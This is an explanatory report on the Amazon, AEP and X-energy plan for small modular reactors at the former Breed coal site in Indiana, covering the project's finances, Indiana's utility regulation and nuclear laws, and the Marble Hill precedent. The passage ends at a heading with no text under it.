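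Power Magazine described the partners as having committed to mobilize as much as $50 billion in public and private investment, but X-energy (2025) wrote only that they "aim to mobilize up to $50 billion". X-energy gave no minimum and named no one who would put up the money. Doosan's chairman called the deal a memorandum of understanding, a type of agreement that usually doesn't commit anyone to spend money. By April 2026 X-energy was describing it to investors as a "joint compact" outlining an intention to collaborate.

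Doosan made a firmer promise in December 2025, when it signed a reservation agreement with X-energy and committed to building a new factory for small modular reactors. Doosan also owns part of X-energy, so like Amazon it would benefit from orders both directly and as a shareholder.

### The stock offering and Amazon's stake

X-energy sold its first shares to the public in April 2026. It priced 44.3 million of them at $23 each, well above the $16 to $19 it had expected, according to ESG Today's *Amazon-Backed Nuclear Tech Company X-Energy Raises Over $1 Billion in IPO*. That brought in $1.02 billion before the banks' fees. The banks could also buy another 6.6 million shares, and the total that X-energy later reported, about $1.1 billion after fees, fits with their having bought all of them:

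*(44.25 million + 6.64 million shares) × $21.68 after fees = about $1.10 billion*

X-energy plans to earn money from technology fees, services and fuel. It does not intend to build, own or operate the plants that use its reactors, though it may put some development money into the early stages of a project. The share offering helps keep X-energy in business, but someone else has to pay for the construction in Indiana.

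Amazon held 65.8 million shares after the offering, worth about $1.5 billion at the offering price. X-energy puts this at 23.4% of its Class A stock, the kind that the public can buy. Amazon's share of the total votes is smaller, about 17%, because the founder, Kam Ghaffarian, and other early owners also hold Class B shares, which carry the same votes. Ghaffarian has about 24% of the total votes.

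A large part of Amazon's stake came from the warrant, which it exercised in March 2026. Amazon paid no cash and received units worth about $285 million at $14.54 each, roughly fourteen times the original loan.

### First call on the reactors

X-energy has also given Amazon first priority on the manufacturing slots for Xe-100s from 2031 to 2039. Amazon can assign the slots to utilities and independent power producers that would own and operate the reactors, mainly companies that already run nuclear plants. Energy Northwest fits that description, and so does AEP, which has the Cook plant in Michigan. This clause makes the choice of AEP as a partner much less surprising.

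The rights do not oblige Amazon to buy anything. X-energy must offer Amazon the best prices and terms that any unaffiliated customer gets, along with a comparable allocation of fuel. Amazon also has a right of first refusal on part of X-energy's scheduled deliveries. If X-energy cannot provide a reserved slot, it must make commercially reasonable efforts to find a replacement. Any company that takes over X-energy's manufacturing assets must also honor the slots.

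Starting five years after the first Amazon-backed plant enters commercial operation, X-energy must make payments to Amazon that reflect how far its costs have fallen, measured against the electricity prices in the first projects' contracts. In effect, Amazon accepts expensive power from the early plants and gets some of the money back if later ones are cheaper. If the first plant starts operating in the early 2030s, the payments would begin in the second half of that decade. A utility like AEP or its ratepayers would not automatically receive any of this money.

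X-energy lists these rights among the risks to its business. If Amazon delays or declines to use its slots, X-energy could be left with unused capacity, or could have made other customers wait unnecessarily. By June 2026 X-energy was exploring plants with Talen Energy in Pennsylvania and with two utilities in Kentucky. For most of the 2030s, Amazon would have priority over these companies unless it gave them some of its slots.

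Amazon's stake in X-energy gives it only a small interest in the company charging a high price. If Amazon covers a plant's full costs, cutting a reactor's price by a dollar saves Amazon a dollar and costs it roughly 17 cents as a shareholder.

### Power from existing plants

Amazon needs some of its electricity before the 2030s. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in July 2025 that power was "the single biggest constraint" on the growth of its cloud business, and its largest nuclear contracts are with plants that already run. World Nuclear News reported that Talen is to supply up to 1,920 MW from its Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania by 2032. Power Magazine puts the contract at $18 billion over 17 years. Amazon first wanted to expand a direct connection between the plant and its data center, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission blocked the expansion in November 2024, and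 the companies agreed to use the public grid instead. The Calvert Cliffs contract of September 2026 adds 690 MW, for a total of 2,610 MW, over half of the 2039 goal. Amazon avoids the risk of building anything with these contracts, but they mostly redirect electricity that other customers could have used. Talen is looking at ways to increase its reactors' output, though. Cascade and the Sullivan County project would together add 1,920 MW of new supply, as much as Amazon is due to buy from Susquehanna.

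## Indiana's power demand and its laws for new reactors, up to September 2026

Indiana has never had a working commercial nuclear plant. It came closest with Marble Hill, a two-reactor plant on the Ohio River near Madison, which its main owner abandoned half-finished in January 1984. A court ruling on another cancelled plant spared customers most of the bill. In 2025, when one Indiana utility expected its peak demand to more than double, state lawmakers gave utilities a partial way around that ruling.

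### Marble Hill

Public Service Indiana, a utility with about 540,000 customers, owned 83% of the plant. The Wabash Valley Power Association, which served rural cooperatives, owned the rest. Construction began in 1978 with an original estimate of about $1.4 billion, according to TIME's *Nuclear Fissures* (1984). Most of the later estimates come from Public Service Indiana's *Annual Report 1983* (1984):

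| Date | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | about $1.4 billion |
| Start of 1983 | $5.06 billion |
| June 1983 | $5.13 billion |
| October 1983 | about $7 billion |
| December 1983 (state task force) | $7.7 billion |

Some of this was due to bad workmanship. Crews routinely failed to repair air pockets in the concrete properly, and changes to the steelwork for earthquake safety put the project behind schedule. But about three-quarters of the October 1983 increase, some $1.4 billion, was the cost of financing the plant for two more years. The company had to pay its lenders and investors throughout construction, and it expected to recover that money only once the plant ran. Meanwhile, it counted the financing cost as income, which made up $3.48 of its $4.46 in earnings per share in 1983. More than three-quarters of its reported profit that year was therefore not cash.

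Accounts give different dates for the cancellation of the Marble Hill plant because Public Service Company of Indiana abandoned it in stages. The company stopped construction on 3 January 1984 and announced on 16 January that it could not afford to continue. It gave up its federal construction permit on 1 March 1985, according to its *Site Stabilization Plan for Marble Hill Nuclear Generating Station* (1985).

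Reports of how much was spent on Marble Hill also differ. TIME put the figure at about $2.5 billion, the most for any nuclear project abandoned up to then. Public Service Indiana had invested $2.3 billion by the end of 1983, including $230 million of nuclear fuel, and Wabash Valley, the other owner, sued it for $466 million to recover its own share. Without the fuel, the two owners' spending totals about $2.5 billion, which may be how TIME reached its figure. Public Service Indiana expected its own share to pass $2.8 billion after it settled with contractors and suppliers.

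Governor Robert Orr had appointed five businessmen to decide whether the plant was worth finishing. They concluded that the company would need no new capacity until 1993 or later, and that shareholders should absorb most of the loss. The company answered that customers should pay because it had spent the money prudently on their behalf.

In November 1985, the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that a utility could not charge customers for a smaller nuclear plant, Bailly, that it had cancelled before the plant produced any electricity. The Northern Indiana Public Service Company had cancelled Bailly in 1981 after spending $206 million, and state regulators had let it charge customers $191 million of that over 15 years. *Citizens Action v. Northern Indiana Public* (1985) overturned the regulators' decision. The judges held that under state law customers pay for property that is "used and useful" in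 serving them, which Bailly had never been. They compared the utility to a carmaker that cancels a factory before it makes any sports cars and so has no customers to recover the cost from.

Public Service Indiana then wrote off much of its investment and stopped paying dividends on its common stock for three years, according to *PSI decides to write off most of its $2.7B Marble Hill investment*. Its share price had already fallen from $27 to $9.25 in the year before the cancellation. Customers also paid a negotiated rate increase of 8.2%, and a 5% emergency surcharge became permanent. These increases kept the company solvent, and part of the money went toward the plant. When Congress cut corporate taxes in 1986, regulators let the company keep charging customers as if its taxes had not fallen, a difference of about $14 million a year. The Indiana Supreme Court agreed with a consumer group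 that this was a disguised charge for Marble Hill in *Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana, Inc. v. Public Service Co. of Indiana* (1991).

Federal and cooperative lenders had financed Wabash Valley's share of Marble Hill, according to the Indiana Supreme Court's decision in *National Rural Utilities Cooperative Finance Corporation*. Wabash Valley filed for bankruptcy in 1985, and regulators refused it a rate increase to repay the debt. The federal government had lent it $650 million and sued in 1988 over the $500 million still owed, according to *Marble Hill Nuclear Power Plant* on the hobby site Abandoned Online. Shareholders took most of the loss, and customers paid higher rates.

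### A peak of 7,000 MW by 2030

Indiana Michigan Power expects its Indiana peak, the highest demand it has to meet at any moment, to rise from 2,800 MW to more than 7,000 MW by 2030. Utility Dive traced the figure to an IURC decision of February 2025 on contract terms for data centers. The Sullivan County project would meet a little under a quarter of the increase:

- 7,000 MW − 2,800 MW = 4,200 MW
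- 960 MW ÷ 4,200 MW = about 23%

Most of the known growth comes from a few sites. Amazon broke ground in October 2024 on an $11 billion data-center campus near New Carlisle, in northern Indiana, and Google is building a $2 billion data center in Fort Wayne. Microsoft announced a $1 billion project in La Porte. That site is in the Northern Indiana Public Service Company's territory, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Indiana ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company*, so it may add little to Indiana Michigan Power's peak demand. In early 2025, Indiana Michigan Power was also talking to other potential customers of this size.

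Indiana Michigan Power has about 482,000 retail customers in 24 counties in the north and east-central parts of the state. Sullivan County, on the western border, is not one of them. The county would get the plant's jobs and its spent fuel, but most people living nearby presumably buy their electricity from other companies. The customers whose bills the plant's cost could affect live mainly around Fort Wayne, South Bend and Muncie.

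The forecast could easily be wrong. *State Regulators Approve Indiana Michigan Power Plan to Meet Surging Demand* (Burke, 2026) reported that Indiana Michigan Power expected demand on its system to rise by nearly 100% by 2030, compared with the 150% rise in the Indiana peak. The two figures may cover different things, since the utility also serves Michigan. Its neighbor, the Northern Indiana Public Service Company, expects 2,600 to 8,600 MW of new demand by 2035, a range too wide to give much guidance on how much to build. Public Service Indiana's electricity sales grew by 0.1% in 1983, though the company had been sure that its customers would need Marble Hill.

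The state's consumer advocate, the Office of Utility Consumer Counselor, wanted Indiana Michigan Power to show which customers of 150 MW or more in its forecast had signed service agreements and which the utility only predicted would come.

### Why the reactors would come too late for 2030

If AEP had taken just a year from October 2026 to prepare a construction permit application, and the NRC had reviewed it in 18 months, construction could have started in the spring of 2029. That would have left less than two years to build and test the first of the plant's twelve reactors by the end of 2030. China's HTR-PM, which has only two reactors, took about nine years from the start of construction to its first power. Amazon's reserved manufacturing slots don't begin until 2031 in any case.

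In January 2025 AEP estimated that it was "at least a decade away" from using a small reactor commercially, meaning 2035 or later. Its chief executive, Bill Fehrman, spoke of gas plants and fuel cells for current needs and small reactors for the future.

Gas plants are therefore due to supply much of the power. In April 2026 Indiana Michigan Power (2026) asked the IURC for permission to acquire Sycamore Riverside, a 918 MW plant that the developer Invenergy would build beside the retired Breed coal plant. The utility expected a decision by the end of 2026 and planned to take over the plant in March 2029. In July Indiana Michigan Power (2026) applied to build a 1,520 MW gas plant at Rockport, in southern Indiana, where its coal units are due to retire. It expected a decision in early 2027 and hoped to have the plant running by summer 2030.

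The utility wants Sycamore Riverside mainly for hours of peak demand, because its simple combustion turbines would start quickly but waste a lot of heat. Rockport would be a combined-cycle plant, which uses the hot exhaust from its gas turbines to make steam for another turbine. It would burn less gas per MWh and, like a nuclear plant, run much more of the time.

Together they would supply 2,438 MW, or 58% of the forecast increase. But Indiana Michigan Power also has 1,497 MW of coal capacity. If all of it closes, the net gain is 941 MW, slightly less than the nuclear plant would provide. The utility must also keep some capacity in reserve above its peak, so it would still need well over 3,000 MW from elsewhere.

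Indiana Michigan Power is getting some of its added capacity by buying existing plants. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (IURC) approved its purchase of the Oregon Clean Energy Center, which the utility expected to own from March 2026, according to its *I&M Receives IURC Approval for Oregon Clean Energy Center Purchase*. The utility also asked the IURC to approve a contract with Google that covers both clean capacity and cuts in Google's power use when the grid is short of power, and the commission issued its order in April 2026. Indiana Michigan Power is also seeking to run its two reactors at the Cook plant until 2054 and 2057, which would add no capacity but would avoid a much bigger gap later.

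If all this works, the utility will have met its 2030 demand before a reactor in Sullivan County could start. The nuclear plant would then have to serve later growth, or replace power that the utility buys on the market or generates from gas. Amazon's promise to buy the output would matter more in that case, because the plant would have a customer even after the shortage had passed.

### The settlement on large-load customers

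Indiana Michigan Power has to invest in power plants and lines years before it knows how much electricity the data centers will use. In November 2024 it reached a settlement with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, an industry group, the state's consumer advocate and the Citizens Action Coalition, the consumer group from the Marble Hill case. The settlement covers new or expanded sites with contracts for at least 70 MW, and companies with contracts for at least 150 MW across several sites.

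Such a customer must sign up for at least 12 years, up from two under the old terms. It may add up to five years at the start, while it builds up to its full demand. The utility bases part of its charges on the customer's highest demand in any 15 minutes of the month. Under the settlement, this billed demand must be at least 80% of the customer's contracted capacity, or 80% of its highest monthly figure in the past 11 months. The old minimum was 60%.

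Ben Inskeep of the Citizens Action Coalition worked out what the new terms would mean for a 1,000 MW data center that would normally pay $492 million a year:

| | Minimum yearly payment | Share of the normal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Old terms | $173 million | 35% |
| Settlement | $332 million | 67% |

Over 12 years at full contracted capacity, the new minimum would guarantee the utility about $4 billion, even if the data center stood empty.

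The customer must also put up collateral worth 24 times its highest expected monthly bill, not counting fuel. The collateral can be cash, a bank letter of credit or a guarantee from the customer's parent company. Companies with strong credit ratings and plenty of cash on hand are exempt, so Amazon probably is too.

After five years, a customer can cut its contracted capacity by up to 20% without a penalty if it gives 41 months' notice. To make a larger cut or leave, it must give 42 months' notice and pay an exit fee, which The Indiana Lawyer called "potentially hefty". The IURC approved the settlement in February 2025 with one change, requiring the utility to submit any planned reduction of more than 20% for review.

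These protections are strong compared with the old tariff. Kerwin Olson, who leads the Citizens Action Coalition, praised them in Indiana Michigan Power (2024), even though his group fought Marble Hill in court. The technology companies also agreed to give $500,000 a year each for five years, $7.5 million in all, to help low-income households.

Still, the terms fit a nuclear plant poorly. A plant with a 40-year accounting life has 70% of its cost left to recover after 12 years, and nearly 60% after 17. The settlement also does not specify how the utility should divide the cost of new plants between data centers and other customers. The IURC will decide that in later rate cases, so a large-load customer's minimum payment could be more or less than its fair share.

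The settlement could help nuclear power in a small way. The parties agreed to work on a possible "clean transition" tariff, under which large customers could pay extra to support carbon-free plants. Only the participating customers would bear the cost.

### A rate cut during a building boom

Indiana Michigan Power plans to request a 2027 cut in its base rates, followed by a freeze of several years on all charges except those for fuel. It had not filed the request when it announced the Rockport gas plant in July 2026, but it said neither gas plant would interfere with the cut or the freeze.

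Cutting rates while building billions of dollars' worth of plant sounds implausible, but the arithmetic can work if sales grow faster than costs. Take a utility with $1 billion a year in fixed costs and 10 million MWh in sales, which comes to $100 per MWh. (These numbers are invented.) If new plants double its fixed costs and data centers raise its sales by 150%, the cost falls:

*$2 billion ÷ 25 million MWh = $80 per MWh*

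If only half of the new demand arrives after the utility has built for all of it, the cost rises instead:

*$2 billion ÷ 17.5 million MWh = about $114 per MWh*

The settlement's minimum payments are meant to soften that second outcome. The freeze would protect customers from a bad forecast for a few years, because the utility could not raise non-fuel rates to make up for missing sales. It would not protect them from expensive gas, because it excludes fuel costs, and the utility is about to burn more gas. A freeze that starts in 2027 would probably end before a nuclear plant came into service, so it gives little indication of who would pay for one.

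### Indiana's nuclear measures of 2025

On 10 April 2025 Governor Mike Braun signed Executive Order 25-48, which set up the Nuclear Indiana Coalition to find ways to build reactors in the state. Its tasks include finding federal money, simplifying permits, bringing utilities together with large electricity users, and educating the public. Suzanne Jaworowski, Indiana's secretary of energy and natural resources, leads the coalition. *Annual Report of the Nuclear Indiana Coalition* (Brownlee, 2025) notes that the order also brings in the IURC and the Office of Utility Consumer Counselor. Their involvement is slightly awkward, because the IURC will have to judge any plant that a utility proposes and the Office may have to oppose it.

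The state legislature passed four relevant acts the same spring, of which Senate Enrolled Act 424 matters most to ratepayers. With the IURC's permission, a utility can add up to 80% of its approved development costs for a small modular reactor to customers' bills within three years of spending the money. It must defer the other 20% to its next general rate case. If a utility spent $100 million on site studies, design and licensing, customers could pay $80 million within three years. Split evenly among Indiana Michigan Power's 482,000 Indiana customers, that would be about $55 a year each. A household would probably pay much less, because factories and data centers use far more electricity than homes.

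The new act breaks with the 1985 Bailly ruling, which held that customers owed nothing for a plant until it served them. Under the act, customers can finish paying most of a reactor's development costs before anyone has decided to build it. Lawmakers were free to write this exception because the judges had based their decision on the wording of Indiana's utility law.

Another state law already lets the IURC approve the recovery of costs while "clean energy projects" are being built. If the Sullivan County project qualifies, this law could eventually matter much more than the 2025 act, because construction costs far more than development.

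House Enrolled Act 1007, which Braun signed on 6 May 2025, offers companies a 20% state tax credit for spending on the manufacture of small modular reactors in Indiana. The act counts a reactor of up to 470 MW as small, and an Xe-100 is well within that limit. But the credit applies only to manufacturing in Indiana, and X-energy plans to make its fuel in Tennessee and has reserved heavy components from Doosan in South Korea. Unless X-energy or its suppliers open a factory in Indiana, the credit will do little to reduce the price of the Sullivan County project.

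The act also created a fast track for utilities facing rapid growth. A utility submits a plan for all the plants and contracts it expects to need, and the plan takes effect if the IURC does not rule within 90 days. Utilities can recover costs including those of planning, construction and operation, according to the Indiana General Assembly's *HB1007* (2025). Under a separate optional arrangement, a utility builds for one large customer, which must repay at least 80% of the utility's costs of serving it. On a $1 billion project, other customers could still have to pay up to $200 million.

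Senate Enrolled Act 423 set up a pilot program in which a utility can share a small reactor's costs with a technology company, a reactor manufacturer, a university, a military base or another utility. AEP's arrangement with Amazon and X-energy looks much like the kind of partnership lawmakers intended. Senate Enrolled Act 425 exempts new power plants from some local zoning and building rules, which makes it harder for a county to block one.

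Braun's administration has also announced a program for communities willing to host a reactor, according to IBJ, the Indianapolis business newspaper. The zoning act, by contrast, weakens the power of communities that don't want one. The program probably dates from 2026, since the coalition's annual report for 2025 does not mention it.

### The objections and the state's answers

Consumer and environmental groups argue that charging customers for development in advance puts the risk on people who cannot choose another supplier. If a utility cancels or delays a reactor, its customers may already have paid for years of studies. According to Brownlee, the state answers that the IURC can still refuse imprudent costs and that large new customers must pay most of the extra costs they cause. But the same report says the result "will depend on how specific projects proceed".

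The first part of that answer is weaker than it sounds, because a prudence check does nothing for customers when a sensible project fails. In the Bailly case, regulators let the utility charge customers $191 million because they found its decision to build prudent. The court spared customers the charge because the plant had never run, not because anyone had been careless.

Marble Hill also provides the best argument for charging customers early. Financing costs made up most of the October 1983 increase, and the company ran out of cash long before the plant could produce power to sell. In July 1983 it had proposed raising rates by 8% a year for six years, or 59% in total, partly to reduce borrowing during construction. The state's attorney general concluded that Indiana law did not allow the plan. When customers pay early, the utility pays less interest, so a finished plant can cost them less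 overall. But they benefit only if the plant is finished, and both previous attempts to build a nuclear plant in Indiana failed.

Amazon's funding could make the argument less important in Sullivan County, because AEP has no reason to recover development costs from ratepayers if Amazon covers them. The risk under Act 424 is that ratepayers could be charged for costs Amazon doesn't cover, including those that remain if it stops paying partway through the work.

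Indiana Michigan Power has already tested the fast track, filing its plan in September 2025. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026) describes the complaints. The Office of Utility Consumer Counselor argued that the plan had too little detail on costs to judge whether it was affordable. The cities of Fort Wayne and Marion wanted the utility to keep the costs of serving what their expert called "megaload" customers separate from other customers' costs. They argued that if a data center left and could not pay for the plants it no longer needed, Indiana Michigan Power should bear the loss, not its other customers. A group of industrial users, including Google, wanted closer checks on the price of each new plant.

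By December 2025 the utility had settled with the consumer advocate, the industrial group and Amazon, and the other parties chose not to oppose the deal. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (IURC) approved the revised plan in late January 2026, less than seven weeks after receiving it. The utility still needs the commission's approval for individual projects, and the IURC ruled on the first such filing in September, about four months after the utility submitted it. Four months is quick for a decision that customers may pay for over several decades. The cities' point about who bears the loss applies even more strongly to a nuclear plant, which takes longer to pay off.

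### From Rockport to Sullivan County

Before AEP turned to Sullivan County, it had chosen Rockport for a reactor in Indiana. In November 2024 the state published a Purdue University study of putting small reactors at or near retiring coal plants, which found Rockport suitable. In January 2025 AEP publicly named the site and applied for $50 million from the US Department of Energy, as part of a larger application by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The money would have paid for an early site permit application and a preliminary safety report.

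That plan involved a different reactor, GE Hitachi's 300 MW BWRX-300, which is cooled by ordinary water. Spencer County, where Rockport is, had already passed an ordinance supporting new generation at the site, including small reactors. At the end of 2025 the work still depended on the outcome of the grant application. Indiana Michigan Power's next big announcement about the site was the gas plant, in July 2026.

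AEP's statements about Rockport do not explain why Sullivan County came next, but there are likely reasons. The Rockport application tied that site to GE Hitachi's reactor, while Amazon's reserved slots are for the Xe-100, so using another site let AEP pursue both designs. Rockport will also be busy, with about 1,200 workers due to build the gas plant there between 2027 and 2030, though the utility says the site has room for several kinds of generation.

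As a former coal site, Breed has some of the same advantages. Sycamore Riverside would also be Invenergy's third project in the county. Having a gas plant next door may not be entirely helpful, because the two plants would send up to 1,878 MW into the grid from almost the same spot, and AEP would have to find out whether the lines in the area can carry it.

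## October 2026: what the three companies signed

In July 2026, before AEP announced the plant, its chief executive, Bill Fehrman, told investors on an earnings call that the company would need "robust capital protection measures" and "clear regulatory and policy support" before it went ahead with any new reactors, according to a summary on the trading site Webull. In October he indicated that the financial condition would be met, saying that the agreements with Amazon and X-energy would provide "all necessary capital protections and financial ...", but he did not describe them.

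### What AEP means by capital protection

AEP had talked about reactors in this way for at least a year. In July 2025 it was working toward early site permits in Indiana and Virginia and assuring investors that it would protect its balance sheet, according to MarketBeat's *American Electric Power Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. A reactor brings in no revenue until it operates, and a utility that runs out of money before then can end up like Public Service Indiana after Marble Hill.

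AEP's fuel cell plant near Cheyenne, Wyoming, gives a better idea of what it wants from a customer. In January 2026 AEP agreed to buy about $2.65 billion of fuel cells for the plant, and signed a 20-year deal with an unnamed customer to take all the output. If the deal's conditions were not met, AEP would get back everything it had spent, according to a Reuters report in Sofokleous10's *Η American Electric Power υπέγραψε συμφωνία ύψους 2,65 δισεκ. δολαρίων για κυψέλες* (2026). When the customer later asked to change the timing, AEP negotiated compensation for that too. AEP could therefore order the fuel cells early with little risk of losing money if the deal collapsed.

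A similar clause in Indiana would require Amazon to repay AEP for its studies and license applications if Amazon backed out, and a company of Amazon's size could easily afford that. Protecting AEP during construction would be much harder, because the sum at risk would run to billions of dollars and could keep growing. Fehrman's statement doesn't make clear whether the safeguards cover construction or only the present work.

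AEP also has to consider its planned rate cut and freeze in Indiana. The cut would save residential customers $100 a year from 2027 and the freeze would last three years, according to Infobae's *Amazon tendrá 12 reactores nucleares pequeños para alimentar sus centros de datos* (2026). The freeze would end around 2030, about when the owner might have to commit to the reactors, so a request to raise bills for a nuclear plant then would stand out.

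### Two agreements and an intended contract

The joint development agreement covers the feasibility work. AEP contributes the land and its experience running a nuclear plant, and X-energy contributes the reactor design. Accounts differ on whether Amazon also signed. RTTNews' *AEP Partners With Amazon And X-energy On Indiana Nuclear Study* (2026), a wire summary of AEP's announcement, names all three companies as parties. X-energy told investors that the agreement is between itself and AEP, with Amazon providing money. The Vanguard USA reported that the money comes through a funding agreement.

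X-energy's description is probably more exact, since it comes from one of the parties. The difference could matter if the companies disagreed about the site or the design, because a party to the agreement may have a formal say, while a funder may only be able to withhold its next payment.

X-energy said only that Amazon would provide "certain project development funding", so AEP or X-energy may be paying for part of the work. X-energy warned that the milestone payments also depend on other conditions.

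Paying by milestones limits Amazon's losses. Suppose Amazon had promised a hypothetical $100 million in five equal instalments, and drilling at the site revealed a serious problem just after it paid the second. Amazon would have spent $40 million and might be free to stop. AEP and X-energy would have to pay for any work already begun toward the third milestone, unless their contract with Amazon includes a repayment clause like the one in Wyoming.

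Amazon does not appear to have signed the purchase contract yet. RTTNews reported only that Amazon "intends" to buy the power on terms that cover the plant's costs. D'Attaray calls Amazon the plant's first customer, so there may be others, but a buyer that covers all the costs would presumably want most or all of the output.

### What the companies have kept private

On 14 October, five days before the Indiana announcement, AEP announced that it would go ahead in Wyoming and named Google as the customer. It gave far more detail about that plant, as RTTNews' *American Electric Power To Build $4 Bln Google Fuel Cell Project* (2026) shows:

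| | Wyoming fuel cells | Sullivan County project |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 702 MW | 960 MW |
| Cost | About $4 billion | Undisclosed |
| Owners | AEP 92%, investment funds nearly 8% | Undisclosed |
| Purchase contract | 20 years | Intended, length undisclosed |
| If the deal falls through | AEP recovers its spending (January terms) | Undisclosed |
| Start of construction | 2026 | No date announced |
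| Start of operation | By the end of 2028 | No date announced |

The comparison is a little unfair because the Wyoming plant is ready to build. The companies can't sensibly set a price for Sullivan County's electricity until they know roughly what the reactors would cost, and the length of a contract usually depends on the price, so they may not have agreed on either yet.

Amazon's development funding, by contrast, must already have milestones, a method for setting the amounts, and presumably rules for ending it, but the companies have chosen not to publish them. These are the terms that matter soonest to Indiana Michigan Power's customers, because the utility can now ask to charge them for development costs that nobody else covers.

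Ownership of the plant is not fully settled. Infobae reports that Amazon will not own it and that AEP would operate it through Indiana Michigan Power, which suggests a regulated plant in the utility's rate base. But a separate company could own the reactors and hire the utility to run them, and AEP already uses a separate company for the Wyoming plant. On the July call, Fehrman said AEP was finding it "very intriguing" to consider a "GenCo," a generating company separate from the regulated utility, to serve the largest cloud companies in West Virginia and other states. If a GenCo owned the Sullivan County project, ratepayers would be less exposed to its costs and AEP's shareholders would be more exposed, so AEP would need stronger guarantees from Amazon.

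### The $100 billion investment plan

Nine days after the announcement, American Electric Power published a plan to invest $100 billion from 2027 through 2031, including $36 billion for power generation. The company did not break down the $36 billion by plant, and it did not mention the Sullivan County project or nuclear power when it presented the plan.

AEP's five-year spending plan may include some early work on the reactors, but it probably leaves out most of their cost. AEP described the plan's generation spending as backed by long-term customer contracts, and the companies have not announced a signed contract for Sullivan County. Also, if the owner committed to building at the end of 2029, only two years of the plan would remain, and spending on a large plant usually peaks more than two years after such a commitment.

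Fehrman also said that AEP wants new large-load customers to "bear the incremental system costs they create". This goal is broader than protecting AEP's own capital because it covers power lines as well as plants. The statement does not specify how much of the cost of a shared line or a reserve plant counts as incremental, which regulators and customers tend to dispute.

### Who is paying for what

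Several reports overstated Amazon's commitment. UA.News' *Amazon signs deal to finance nuclear energy facility in Indiana*, citing The Verge, reported that Amazon had agreed to finance the plant's construction. Amazon has not announced that it will. X-energy warned its investors that the parties might not be able to obtain financing for the project, which suggests that Amazon had not already promised the money.

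Someone has to fund construction several years before payments for the electricity begin, and no one has publicly offered to do so. A purchase contract that covers all of a plant's costs is easily mistaken for this funding because it eventually pays for construction through the price of the electricity.

TechRadar's *Amazon is spending over $1 billion on a new nuclear energy project* gives a figure for Amazon's contribution in its headline but calls it speculation in the article. It inferred the figure from Amazon's statement that it is investing billions in nuclear projects overall, and from Amazon's leading role in X-energy's fundraising. Neither is strong evidence of the budget for one feasibility study. For comparison, AEP sought a $50 million grant for early permit work at Rockport. Preparing a twelve-reactor plant could easily cost several times that, but spending more than $1 billion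 before anyone had decided to build would be surprising.

Indiana Michigan Power expects demand from its Indiana customers to rise from 2,800 to more than 7,000 MW. Infobae and TuttoTech both make the smaller error of presenting this as a forecast for the whole state. Indiana already uses several times 2,800 MW, so the reactors would add a much smaller share to the state's supply than these articles imply.

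### The end of 2029

The Italian report of a decision by the end of 2029 comes from TuttoTech, which attributes the date to the companies without naming a document or a spokesperson. X-energy's release doesn't give the date. TuttoTech's article is accurate on most other points, so the date may well come from a briefing or an interview, but for now the only support for it is one sentence in that article.

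TechRadar reported that an X-energy representative told the South Bend Tribune, an Indiana newspaper, that the plant could be running by the mid-2030s, but cautioned that this could change. That fits AEP's January 2025 estimate that it was at least a decade away from using a small reactor.

The two dates are compatible, but the schedule is tight. The end of 2029 is a little over 38 months after the announcement. A year to prepare an application and 18 months for the NRC to review it would take 30 of those months, leaving about eight for delays and contract negotiations. A commitment at the end of 2029 and a start-up in mid-2035 would then allow five and a half years for construction. China's two-reactor HTR-PM took about nine years to reach the grid, so X-energy would have to build much faster, even if it needed only the first few of the twelve reactors by then. A delay of several years would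 not be unusual for a new type of reactor.

### How Amazon can claim power from the public grid

The plant would send its electricity into the regional grid, where it would mix with power from gas, coal, wind and other sources. Nobody can direct a particular plant's electricity to a particular customer. Amazon's $11 billion campus near New Carlisle, more than 150 miles north of the Breed site, would draw on the same mixture as the houses around it.

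What Amazon can buy is the right to count the power as its own. A meter at the plant records each MWh that it delivers, and a tracking system can issue a certificate for that MWh. Whoever holds the certificate can claim the carbon-free electricity, then retire the certificate so that nobody else can use it. The calculation is simple:

*Carbon-free share = certificates retired ÷ MWh the data center used*

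If the campus used 8 million MWh in a year and Amazon retired 7.6 million certificates from the reactors, Amazon could claim that the reactors supplied 95% of the campus's electricity.

Google has a similar arrangement. The Tennessee Valley Authority will buy power from Hermes 2, an advanced reactor due to start in 2030, and Google will receive the clean energy credits, according to Value the Markets' *Utility to buy power from advanced nuclear plant*. The reactor is in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Google's data centers are elsewhere in Tennessee and in Alabama. Amazon's contract with Talen, announced in June 2025, also provides for nuclear power delivered over the public grid, according to Power Magazine.

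A company could match all of its yearly electricity use with solar certificates and still run on gas every night. A reactor's output is steady, so Amazon's claim would be fairly accurate hour by hour, except when reactors were shut down for repairs.

If Amazon takes the certificates, Indiana Michigan Power cannot also tell its other customers that they are getting carbon-free power from Sullivan County. Those customers could still benefit from the plant's capacity. Utilities have to show that they have enough capacity for the hours of highest demand, and up to 960 MW of reliable supply would meet a substantial part of that requirement. The companies have also not disclosed whether the utility could use that capacity for all its customers or only to serve Amazon.

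### The Breed site

The Breed plant stood near Fairbanks, on the Indiana side of the Wabash River, south of Terre Haute. It had a single coal unit of under 500 MW and closed in 1994. AEP has since demolished it. X-energy says the reactors would be "near the former site", while other accounts put them on it, and the companies may not have settled on the exact location.

Developers like old coal sites for four reasons, and Breed offers some of them more clearly than others.

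The land is the surest advantage, because AEP already owns it and does not have to negotiate with dozens of farmers or persuade a county to give up an undeveloped site. Twelve Xe-100s would also take up less land than many other power sources with the same output. But coal plants often leave ash and contaminated soil, and AEP would have to deal with any that lay in the way. The companies must also study the ground to a far stricter standard than the coal plant's builders did in the 1950s. The site is close to the Wabash Valley seismic zone, and miners have dug coal in the county for more than a century.

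The Wabash can supply cooling water, but because air cooling is also possible, the river is useful without being essential.

AEP would probably have to add equipment, and perhaps new lines, to the site's existing grid connection. The connection is still useful, because a former power plant site usually has transmission lines or routes for them nearby, and new routes can take many years to approve. But the reactors would produce about twice as much power as the old coal unit. Together with the Sycamore Riverside gas plant next door, they would produce around four times as much.

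Workers are the weakest of the four. A utility replacing a coal plant that has just closed can retrain people who already know turbines, pumps and electrical equipment, but Breed's staff left more than 30 years ago, and most have presumably retired. Merom, a large coal plant in the same county that was still running in 2025, is a more likely source of experienced people, though its owner will want to keep them for as long as it operates.

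### A thousand jobs to build it, a hundred to run it

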